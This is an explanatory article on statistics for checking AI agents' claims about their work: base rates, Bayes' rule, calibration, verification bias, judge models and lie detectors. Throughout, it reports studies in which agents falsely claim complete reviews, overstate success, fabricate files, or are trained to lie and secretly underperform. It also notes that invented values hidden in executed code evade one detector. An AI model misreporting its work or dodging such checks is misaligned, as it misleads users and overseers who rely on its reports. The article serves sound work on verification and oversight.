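# How to act on uncertain verdicts about whether an AI system's statements are true

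## AI declarations and the two ways a check on them can err

AI systems now finish much of their work with a statement about it. An agent (a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a file editor or a booking system) may end by saying that a refund has gone out, that all tests pass, or that a paper it cites exists. A manager then relies on that statement to close a ticket, a developer to merge code, or another program to start the next step. Because the statement may be false, the people who deploy these systems add checks before anyone acts on it, but the checks are sometimes wrong too. Doctors and factory inspectors faced the same problem long before AI, and most of the methods for handling it come from statistics and decision theory.

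A *declaration* is a statement by an AI system, about the world or about its own work, that someone may act on. A *check* is any outside procedure that tests a declaration, such as a sensor, a comparison with a log, a second model acting as judge, or a human expert. The check returns a *verdict* of true, false or inconclusive. *Ground truth* is the actual fact or, where nobody can establish it directly, the most reliable later evidence of it.

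*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes a case in which an airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the airline's database has no record of this. The agent's message is the declaration, and the database is the ground truth. One possible check is a second model that reads the conversation and decides whether the refund happened.

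Ground truth is often less certain than a database entry. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, collected 395 claims that users had disputed and that the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They still had to leave 56 unclassified because the surviving records did not establish what state the work had been in. They also distinguish claims that the records contradict from claims that go beyond what the records show. An agent that never ran the tests may still be right that they pass, but it cannot truthfully declare that it ran them.

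### What declarations are about

The subject of a declaration determines where to find the evidence for it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) sorts 6,623 Reddit complaints about agents, and its categories of misrepresentation divide fairly cleanly by subject.

- **Work done.** The agent reports which actions it took and what came of them. One user learned later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. Logs and transcripts can usually settle such declarations. They made up 10.3% of the complaints.
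- **The world.** The agent reports that a file exists, that a service is running, or that a source supports a sentence. Someone has to look at the file, the service or the source. False statements about the agent's working environment made up 3.2% of the complaints and bad references another 0.8%.
- **The system itself.** The agent reports which tools and abilities it has. One agent told its user that it could not email anyone, although it had a Gmail connector. The system's configuration is the place to look. These made up 3.1%.

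The percentages measure what people post about, which is a poor guide to what they experience. When Mittal and colleagues showed concrete scenarios to 73 experienced users and asked which failures they had met, the answers did not correlate with the ranking on Reddit. The Gmail case also shows that a system's false declaration does not always make the system look good.

An AI system's report can count as deceptive without being a lie. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) formally define deception by comparing two scores that rate a task as a success or failure, one based on the agent's final report and the other on the full record of its actions. Deception occurs when the report scores higher than the record. They state explicitly that this does not presuppose a malicious policy.

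*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can make false statements with no visible intent to deceive. The researchers gave a model a single mathematical proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign off on the proof. In the runs where it did, the model restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form, as if the file contained that version, and said it had checked the argument line by line. Perhaps the model recognised a familiar argument and rebuilt it from memory, though the paper offers this only as an interpretation. The motive matters little to someone deciding whether to rely on the sign-off, since the proof is still wrong.

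### How often declarations are false

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, published in September 2026, to measure one narrow kind of false declaration, in which an agent claims to have reviewed files it never opened. They gave twelve models five review tasks: auditing security, reviewing infrastructure, deciding whether to release a payments service, vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's next stretch of work from 519 documents. Eight commercial models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

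The measurement of coverage involves no judgement. For every file the researchers listed the lines that occur nowhere else in the material, and a file counts as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of the agent's tools. That is a lenient standard, since one line out of hundreds is enough. Agents still failed to touch every file in 67.9% of runs. A judge model then read the final report of each incomplete run, together with the list of untouched files, and sorted it:

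| What the report did about the gap | Runs | Share of the 774 incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% misled the reader, either by making a false claim or by not disclosing that they were incomplete. The rate ranged from 59% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported having read all of them in full. Omissions can be harder to identify. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but did not mention that it had left 85 of them unread.

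The researchers had planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers knew that part of the material remained unread.

The choice of tasks probably limits how widely these rates apply more than the judge model does. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler material did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to agent work in general. When they had the judge model assess each incomplete run eight times, it gave the same answer every time in 91% of cases. The benchmark does show that this kind of false declaration occurs in every model tested, on feasible tasks, with no pressure in the prompt to conceal anything.

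Impossible tasks produce the same pattern. Guo and colleagues gave eleven models, current in 2025, a set of 200 tasks with broken tools, missing files or files that lacked the answer. When agents could not open the file they needed, the share of runs in which they failed to report this ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. Some agents created a fake file and presented it as the download.

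Evidence from ordinary use is messier. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026) found 16,118 episodes in 20,574 real coding sessions in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had reported inaccurately on its own work. Developers objected less often per message between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of their objections concerned inaccurate reports. The method finds only what a developer noticed and complained about, so it misses false reports that developers believed.

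Yang and colleagues avoided that problem by drawing work reports at random from real sessions and comparing each one with the record of the work before it. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. Reports averaged nearly six claims that the researchers could settle, and the published accuracy figures for their detector imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. The 37% rate applies when someone acts on a report as a whole, and the rate of about 20% applies when someone acts on a single statement in it.

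### What goes wrong in a work report

Yang and colleagues sorted the 339 claims they could classify among the admitted errors into four categories and eleven subtypes. A claim can have more than one label, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Category | Share | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | Incomplete work reported as complete (32.4%); behaviour promised under conditions the code does not handle (20.9%); an intermediate result offered as proof that the whole thing works (16.5%) |
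| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong check outcomes (6.2%), wrong action history (3.8%), wrong quantities (3.2%) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Unsupported causes (7.4%), incorrect technical rules (5.0%) |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Evidence credited to the wrong object (3.8%), the wrong version (3.5%) or the wrong source (0.9%) |

An agent's false report more often overstates real work than invents it. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user's request was tracking, so the changes were never delivered. Another reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy", but the health result, though real, was for the previous version, and the new one was not yet running. A third ran a code checker, kept only the summary line showing that 236 files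 had been checked, and reported "All clean". That line can appear even when there are errors, and a later run found one.

In these cases, a quick check would have found the evidence it looked for, because the tests had passed and the service was up. But a check that returns "true" after confirming either fact has tested a different statement from the one the agent made. The shares in the table come only from errors that a user challenged and the agent conceded, so errors that are hard to notice are probably more common than the table suggests.

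### Ten thousand completion reports

This example uses a fictional company and invented, round numbers to show what happens when declarations go through an imperfect check. The company's agents file 10,000 completion reports, each declaring that a customer's task is done. The *base rate*, the proportion of declarations that are false before anyone runs a check, is 5%.

The company checks every report. A *flag* is a verdict of false that nobody has acted on yet. The check flags 90% of false declarations (its *detection rate*) and 10% of true ones (its *false-alarm rate*). For simplicity, this check never returns "inconclusive".

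A flag costs nothing until the company acts on it. If the company treats a true report as false, it makes a *false accusation*, which costs $40. If it treats a false report as true, the error is a *missed falsehood*, which costs $400. Having an expert examine one report costs $15.

Of the 500 false reports, the check flags 90%, or 450, and passes 50. Of the 9,500 true reports, it flags 10%, or 950, and passes 8,550.

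| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| True reports | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

A manager who sees only the verdicts has 1,400 flagged reports, of which 450 are actually false. The check's *precision*, the share of flagged declarations that are false, is therefore 32%. About two flags in three are false alarms, even though the check catches nine in ten false reports. The detection rate divides the 450 correct flags by the 500 false reports, while precision divides them by all 1,400 flags. The check wrongly flags a tenth of the true reports, but there are so many true reports that these false alarms outnumber the correct flags.

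A pass is much stronger evidence. Of the 8,600 reports that the check passes, 50 are false, which is 0.6%.

### Bayes' rule

The same calculation in probabilities is *Bayes' rule*, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. To find how probable it is that a flagged report is false, take the probability that a report is both false and flagged, and divide by the probability that a report is flagged at all:

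P(false | flag) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 0.32

Multiply the top and the bottom by 10,000 and the counts come back, 450 over 1,400.

The rule is easier to apply mentally with odds. Before the check, the odds that a report is false are 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19. A flag is nine times as likely when the report is false as when it is true (90% against 10%), so its *likelihood ratio* is nine. Multiplying the odds by nine gives 9 to 19, which is again a 32% probability. For a pass, the likelihood ratio is 10% over 90%, or one ninth, and the odds fall to 1 to 171, or 0.6%. The likelihood ratio comes from the check and the starting odds come from the stream of reports, so the check's error rates alone don't determine how likely a flagged report is to be false.

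Real starting odds vary widely. Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs in which the final state of the database showed whether the task had succeeded. In 616 of them, the agent claimed success although the task had failed. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of such claims were false, close to the fictional company's 5%. That share was about 12% in the retail tasks and 0.4% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also look at the state of the system. Advani does not attribute the difference to the customer's access, since only one setting allowed it. In OverclaimBench, at least 53% of the claims to have reviewed every file were false, because 409 runs made the claim falsely and at most 366 could have made it truthfully.

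Suppose the fictional company's check ran on each of these streams and kept its two rates, which a move to a different kind of work by no means guarantees:

| Stream of declarations | Base rate | Flagged reports that are false | Passed reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom tasks | 0.4% | 3% | 0.04% |
| Fictional company | 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| Retail tasks | 12% | 55% | 1.5% |
| Claims of a complete file review | 53% | 91% | 11% |

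In the telecom row, almost every flag is a mistake, so a manager who acted on all of them would mostly be accusing agents that had done the work. In the bottom row, a flag is nearly conclusive, but one in nine passes is false, so she should worry more about the passes.

The base rate also affects how to read an improvement. In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required the agent to hand parts of the review to subagents (copies that it starts and directs) or forbade it to. Requiring subagents reduced the number of misleading reports from about 276 to 183, because the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader rose, however, from 81% to 94%. A manager who knows that a review is incomplete should therefore trust the report on it less than before, but managers usually don't know this,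 and they face fewer misleading reports overall.

### Which error is the "false positive"?

Statisticians call one outcome of a test "positive" and the other "negative", and a false positive is a positive result that is wrong. Either outcome can correctly be called the positive one, so the meaning of "false positive" depends on that choice. A researcher looking for false declarations will usually make "this declaration is false" the positive result, so a false positive is a true declaration flagged as false. If a researcher is instead verifying that tasks are complete, "complete" may be the positive result, and a false positive is then a false report of completion that the check accepted.

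Confusing the two conventions can do serious harm. In the fictional company, the false positive rate is 10% under either convention, because the check flags 10% of true reports and passes 10% of false ones. The rate therefore doesn't show which convention is in use, but it represents 950 errors under one and 50 under the other, and the two kinds of error have very different consequences.

Published error rates are easy to misread because "positive" can refer to either true or false claims. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting their detector's accuracy separately for faithful and unfaithful claims. From those figures, the detector's false positive rate is 2.2% if "positive" means unfaithful and 13% if it means faithful. In Advani's experiments, the meaning changes within a single pipeline. The judge models answer "true" if they find that the agent completed the task, but the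 analysis then converts the answer into a score on which a high value means a false claim of success. The meanings of "precision" and "recall" also depend on which class is positive. When a false declaration is the positive result, "recall" is the usual name for the detection rate. Before using any published error rate, a deployer has to find out which class the paper counts as positive, and then rewrite the figure as the rate at which the check flags true declarations or passes false ones.

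## Measuring how often the check is wrong

The example assumes that the fictional company's check flags 90% of false reports and 10% of true ones. A real deployer has to measure both rates. Published rates are a poor substitute because they describe other people's agents doing other people's tasks. To measure the rates, the deployer needs a *calibration set*, a collection of past declarations known to be true or false. The deployer runs the check on these declarations and counts how many the check gets wrong.

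### Building a calibration set

If the company collects 100 false reports and 100 true ones, and the check flags 90 of the false reports and 10 of the true ones, the estimated detection rate is 90% and the estimated false-alarm rate is 10%. With only 100 reports of each kind, both estimates could be off by chance. Wilson's formula, a standard way to put a 95% confidence interval around a proportion, gives 83% to 94% for the detection rate and 6% to 17% for the false-alarm rate.

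A random sample of 200 reports would not produce that set. At a base rate of 5%, the sample would contain about ten false reports, and if the check flagged nine of them, the interval for the detection rate would run from 60% to 98%. So the company has to search for false reports in sources such as old incidents and customer complaints, and it tends to collect the kinds of falsehood that people notice.

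The order in which the checker is built and the claims are labelled also matters. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) built a checker that traces each number in a paper written by an AI research agent to the result file it came from. They fixed the checker's rules before anyone labelled a claim, so they could not tune the rules to the answers, even unintentionally. They also set aside some papers until development was over, and two people labelled claims from those papers without seeing the checker's verdicts. Across all the labelled papers, the checker certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them (92%, interval 84% to 97%) did come from the right source. On the papers set aside, it was right 27 times out of 29.

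That 92% describes how far to trust a pass, so, like precision, it depends on the base rate.

### Agreement between labellers

Where ground truth rests on human judgement, researchers usually have two people label the same items and report how often they agree. Raw agreement is flattering when nearly all the items belong to one class. Someone who marked every one of the fictional company's reports "true" without reading it would agree with the facts 95% of the time. Cohen's *kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each person uses each label:

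kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) found in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* that kappa can also mislead, but in the other direction. They audited five agents on 108 professional tasks by re-running each task's grading code on the saved output and comparing the result with what the agent had claimed. They then sorted the confirmed false claims of success by severity. A claim is *hard* if the agent reported its work as verified when the work had a concrete defect, such as a missing output file. It is *soft* if the agent overclaimed but the record shows no such defect.

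Two annotators agreed on the severity of 36 out of 40 claims from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because 38 of the 40 were hard, chance agreement was 86%, and kappa was (0.90 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.29, which looks like weak agreement. On a sample from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose false claims were about half soft, kappa for severity was 0.84.

Sediqin and colleagues therefore also give a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which sets chance agreement at 50% and comes to 0.80. This figure reasonably describes how the two people handled those 40 claims, but it isn't evidence that they can recognise a soft claim, because the sample had hardly any. Settling that would take a sample with more soft claims. A deployer who sees a high agreement figure should ask how many items of the rarer class were in the sample.

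A check's detection rate can also vary with the mix of severities among the false claims. Sonnet 4.6 made 55 confirmed false claims on the 97 tasks that the researchers could re-grade, and 26 of those were hard. Claude Opus 5 made 17, of which 15 were hard. A check that caught every hard claim and no soft ones would have a detection rate of 47% on Sonnet 4.6 and 88% on Claude Opus 5.

### Correcting the flag rate

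With both error rates in hand, the company can estimate how many reports are false without finding out which ones. The raw flag rate of 14% is nearly three times too high, because it mixes correct flags with false alarms:

flag rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Here the "true rate" is the actual share of declarations that are false. *Specificity* is one minus the false-alarm rate, or the share of true declarations that the check passes. Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

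true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (detection rate + specificity − 1)

For the company, that is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to model judges and gives a confidence interval for the corrected estimate. The paper counts a correct answer as a "positive", so its two error rates are swapped relative to the ones here. With the company's calibration set of 100 false and 100 true reports, the interval for the 5% estimate runs from 0% to 11%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate and almost none from the 10,000 verdicts, because 95% of the reports are true and a small error in the false-alarm rate applies to all of them. If that rate were 12%, the same flags would imply that only 2.6% of reports were false.

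Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labelling, the company should label about six true reports for every false one. That is the wrong mix for measuring the detection rate, which is measured on false reports. A deployer has to decide which number matters more before paying for labels.

Sometimes the correction isn't worth doing. Lee and colleagues compare it with labelling the same number of random cases by hand and using only those labels. For a check that is right 90% of the time on both classes, their result implies that the correction gives a more precise estimate only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. If the true rate is 5%, the company would do better to label 200 random reports, which would give an estimate to within about three percentage points. The correction is more useful once the calibration set exists, because the company can then track the true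 rate each week without new labels. The estimate stays valid when the share of false reports changes, as long as the check's two error rates stay the same.

Declarations often come in clusters, which makes the simple interval too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of review comments were similar, and corrected the count with 164 labelled pairs. Pairs from one paper are not independent, so the researchers recalculated the estimate 10,000 times, each time randomly redrawing whole papers and the two error rates. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. A deployer who checks six claims from each work report should redraw whole reports for the same reason.

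The more serious danger is that the error rates change. The formula's denominator, detection rate plus specificity minus one, is called *Youden's J*. It is 0.80 for the company's check and zero for a check that flags true and false declarations equally often. The formula divides any error in the numerator by J, so an error of one percentage point becomes 1.25 points when J is 0.80 and ten points when J is 0.10.

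*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's J can vary widely with the model it grades. On biology questions, a judge built on Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, with an interval that included zero. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, one of the corrected comparisons ranked them in the wrong order with apparent confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough gap in J between models made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one.

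The company could have this problem if it switched to a new agent. Suppose 5% of the new agent's reports are false, as before, but its writing style raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 15%. The flag rate rises to about 19%. Using the old error rates, the formula gives an estimate of 11% false reports, and the manager concludes that the share of false reports has doubled. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model before sharing a calibration set between them, which uses some of the labels that sharing would have saved.

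### Verification bias

Many deployers never build a calibration set and learn about the check only by following up its flags. If the company does this, it examines the 1,400 flagged reports, finds that 450 are false, and never examines the other 8,600. Its records then contain 450 known falsehoods, all of which the check flagged, so the detection rate looks like 100%. Medical statisticians call this *verification bias*, which arises when only patients who test positive get the definitive examination. Even if customer complaints expose five of the 50 falsehoods the check missed, the apparent detection rate is still 99%.

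To estimate how often declarations that pass the check are false, the company can examine a random sample of them. Suppose it examines 300 and finds none false. If 1% of passed declarations were false, a sample of 300 would contain no false ones only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of *n* contains no false declarations, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the company would need to examine 3,000 and find none false.

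A bound of 1% on 8,600 passed reports still allows 86 missed falsehoods. The check caught 450, so its detection rate could be as low as 84%. In the example, the check actually missed 50, and a sample of 300 passed reports would include none of them about one time in six. If the sample instead contained two false reports, the best estimate of the detection rate would be 89%, with a range of roughly 69% to 98%. A small sample of passed reports can reveal that a check misses a great deal, but measuring a good check precisely takes a large one.

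Planting known falsehoods takes less work, and it can expose a blind spot that random sampling would take a long time to find. One of Sediqin and colleagues' procedures looks for answers that an agent wrote down without computing them. To test it, they took runs that the procedure had cleared and inserted the correct answer. When the inserted value had no source anywhere in the run, the procedure flagged 36 of 38 cases. When executed code wrote the value out, it flagged 2 of 45. An agent that hides an invented number inside a script will therefore usually escape detection. A detection rate from planted cases applies only to the kinds of falsehood that the testers planted.

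Missing verdicts can also distort the figures. The same procedure returned "not assessed" on 28 of 97 runs by Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, mostly because the agent had left no output with an answer to trace. It flagged 25 of the other 69, which is 26% of all runs but 36% of those with a verdict. If every unassessed run had also been at fault, the share of all runs would be 55%. Sediqin and colleagues give the range of 26% to 55% because the runs that left nothing to inspect are unlikely to be a random sample.

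### Estimating error rates without ground truth

Sometimes it is impractical to establish whether any of the statements are true. Statisticians can still estimate the checks' error rates from how several checks agree and disagree, but they have to make some assumptions.

Hui and Walter worked out the best-known case in 1980. Two checks that run on the same stream of declarations produce four combinations of verdicts. The shares of the four combinations must add up to 100%, so only three are independent. There are five unknowns: a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each check, and the base rate. A second stream with a different base rate adds three independent shares but only one unknown, which gives six equations in six unknowns, and these can be solved.

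This works only if each check has the same error rates in both streams and the two checks' errors are independent given whether the declaration is true. Each check must also be better than chance, because otherwise the data would fit equally well with "true" and "false" swapped. The six numbers are just enough to determine the six unknowns, so they can't also be used to test these assumptions.

Dawid and Skene had published a more general method a year earlier, for several raters who judge the same cases. It starts with a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority verdict, and uses that guess to estimate each rater's error rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each case is true, giving more weight to the raters who seem accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. Three raters are enough for a single stream, but the method needs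 the same independence.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for model judges, which may share their mistakes. Suppose the company ran two copies of its check that always returned identical verdicts. Either method could fit the data perfectly with the estimate that both copies are never wrong and 14% of the reports are false. Even a small set of labelled declarations would reveal the error.

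### Model judges and a simple text classifier

Advani tested model judges and a much simpler text classifier against recorded outcomes. The classifier learns from labelled runs which words and word pairs tend to accompany false claims of success.

Both return a score, and a deployer has to choose the threshold at which to flag. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false declaration gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen true one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, because it compares one false declaration with one true one.

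On tau2-bench, the set of simulated customer-service runs in which about 7% of success claims were false, Advani tried five judge models with five prompts each. The best score, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 after Advani had removed the agent's closing message. Giving judges the full task specification did not help. The text classifier scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data.

The judges seem to have treated confident language as evidence of success. Among failed runs, their failure scores were about 0.3 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent admitted failure than when it claimed success. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025 and had no labelled examples to learn from, while the classifier had thousands of runs. This is a good reason to measure a model judge's accuracy before relying on it, but it doesn't establish how well a current model would do.

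Advani also reports what happens when a deployer flags only the most suspicious runs:

| Runs flagged by the classifier | False successes caught | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

At the 10% setting, half the classifier's flags are false alarms, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The best judge caught only 13% of false successes at the same setting. Advani's conclusion that the classifier finds four to eight times as many for the same amount of human review overstates the gap, because the two were tested on sets with different shares of false successes. The published figures imply that the share was about 7% for the classifier and nearly half for the judge. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs in the judge's set could catch only about a fifth of the false successes. The AUROC comparison doesn't have this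 problem, and it still clearly favours the classifier.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, has coding agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. The classifier scored 0.95 there and the best judge 0.54, but every run in the comparison had failed. The two groups were 1,425 runs in which the agent recorded success and 454 in which it recorded failure. A judge that correctly recognised every run as a failure would have had no reason to rank one group above the other, so a score near 0.5 is not evidence of a bad judge. The classifier was predicting what the agent would claim, which a deployer can read in the database.

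The classifier also performs worse on kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.70, depending on the version. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain brought the simplest version's AUROC back up to between 0.79 and 0.83. The same examples made a more complex version worse, apparently because it overfitted to the small sample. A company that moves its agents to a new kind of work should therefore expect to label a new calibration set, even if it keeps the same check.

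### Lie detectors

Some checks look for signs that the model believes its statement is false. Even a perfect check of this kind would miss honest mistakes, so its detection rate for lies can't be used as its detection rate for all false statements. The rate for lies is also hard to measure, because the tester has to know what the model believes.

Researchers often test lie detectors on *model organisms*, which are models they have trained to have a particular flaw. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) argue in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, that many earlier model organisms may not have been lying. A model that has learned to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence by reflex. In either case, a detector that finds no lie is right, but the test counts its verdict as a miss. One earlier model was trained to act on a secret belief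 that its user was female while denying that it knew the user's gender. On unfamiliar tasks, it treated the user as male 23% of the time.

The researchers trained 13 new models to state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. To test whether the belief carried over to situations unlike the training examples, they set tasks that depended on it indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar reveals the speaker's gender. The models with a secret belief about gender acted on it in 60% or 78% of cases, depending on the base model. Models trained to underperform secretly at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

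The researchers then compared detectors on these trained lies and on lies that a prompt had told the model to tell. They report AUROC and *balanced accuracy*, the average of the detection rate and specificity, for which 0.5 is again chance level:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe: reads the model's internal activity while it answers | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
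| Did-You-Lie probe: asks the model whether it lied and reads its internal activity as it replies | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions: looks for patterns in the model's replies to 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

A fourth detector, a judge model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. A model that lied without writing down its reasons would be harder to catch. Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, though a weaker signal may still help as part of a wider audit.

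The Apollo probe's two scores on trained lies show how much can depend on the threshold. Its AUROC of 0.75 means it still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but its verdicts were barely better than chance. The researchers had set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, and that threshold did not suit the new material.

An error in setting the threshold can also inflate a published result. The original study of the Apollo probe reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false-alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code had set the threshold so that 1% of individual tokens (words or parts of words) scored above it. But the probe judges a response by its average score, so the threshold should have been one that 1% of responses exceed. After they corrected this,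 the detection rate on the same test fell from 96% to 73%.

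## Pricing the two errors and setting a threshold

Once the company has measured its check's accuracy, it knows how likely a flagged report is to be false. It still has to decide whether to accept or reject the report, and that depends on how bad each error would be.

### What each error costs

A false accusation causes unnecessary work. If the airline's agent in Advani's example really had refunded the $686, and the airline treated its message as false, an employee would have to handle the refund again and might pay the customer twice. Anything that depends on the task also has to wait. The error can also hurt a person named in the declaration. For example, rejecting a true report that a customer returned the goods implies that the customer lied. And employees who keep finding that flagged reports were true will eventually stop taking flags seriously.

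A missed falsehood does direct damage, such as a customer never receiving a refund. People may also build on it, as when developers add code to a module because an agent said the module's tests pass. Nobody is looking for the error, so people tend to find it late, when it is harder to trace and repair.

The price of each error should be how much more the wrong decision costs than the right one for the same report. Suppose redoing a task costs the fictional company $30. A false accusation wastes that $30 and causes $10 worth of delay, so it costs $40. A missed falsehood might cost $430 in total, but the company would have spent $30 of that redoing the task even if it had caught the false report immediately, so the error costs $400.

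Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns that it is easy to measure different costs from different starting points. For example, the cost table in a public data set on German bank loans counts the profit a bank loses by refusing a good customer as a cost, but doesn't count the profit it earns by accepting one as a gain. This flaw doesn't change the best decision about each customer, but it makes comparisons of total cost wrong.

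### The two-action rule

Let *p* be the probability that a report is false. Rejecting the report is a mistake only if it is true, so rejection costs (1 − *p*) × C_accusation on average. Accepting it is a mistake only if it is false, so acceptance costs *p* × C_miss. Rejection is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_accusation < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_accusation / (C_accusation + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the *threshold*. For the company it is 40 / (40 + 400), or 9.1%.

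A flagged report has a 32% chance of being false, well above the threshold. On average, rejecting it costs 950/1,400 × $40, or about $27, and accepting it costs 450/1,400 × $400, or about $129. A report that passes has a 0.6% chance of being false, so accepting it costs about $2 and rejecting it about $40.

The company should therefore reject flagged reports even though two-thirds of them are true. Elkan makes the same point about card payments, where a bank can reasonably refuse a large transaction that is probably legitimate. Over all 10,000 reports, following the check costs $58,000, compared with $200,000 for accepting them all and $380,000 for rejecting them all.

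Software often uses a threshold of 50% by default. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, warns that this default is probably not the best choice for a given task. At 50%, the company would accept every flagged report, so the check would have no effect on its decisions.

If a missed falsehood cost twice as much, $800, the threshold would fall to 4.8%. If a false accusation cost twice as much, $80, it would rise to 16.7%. If both costs doubled, the threshold would stay at 9.1%, because it depends only on their ratio. The company should reject flagged reports in all three cases, since 32% is above each threshold.

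A different base rate can change the decision even when the costs stay the same. At the telecom tasks' base rate of 0.4%, only 3% of flagged reports are false, so the company should accept every report, flagged or not. At the 53% base rate for claims of a complete file review, 11% of the reports that pass are false, so the company should reject every report. The verdict doesn't change the decision in either case. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation-checking tools, similarly concludes that language models are worth their cost for this work only where false citations are common or human reviewers filter out the false alarms.

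The costs can also vary from one declaration to the next. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment. If a false accusation always costs $40, the company should reject a flagged report only when missing a falsehood would cost more than about $84. It should reject even a report that passes if missing a falsehood would cost more than $6,840. A deployer who knows the stakes of each declaration can calculate a separate threshold for each.

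### From a probability to a cut-off on the score

Suppose the company's check gives each report a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flags anything that scores 60 or more. The invented figures below divide the 10,000 reports by score and match the totals used so far:

| Score | False reports | True reports | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 325 | 150 | 68% |
| 60–79 | 125 | 800 | 14% |
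| 40–59 | 40 | 600 | 6% |
| 0–39 | 10 | 7,950 | 0.1% |

The cut-off belongs where the share of false reports crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 9.1%, the company should reject reports that score 60 or more, which is what it already does. The total costs confirm this:

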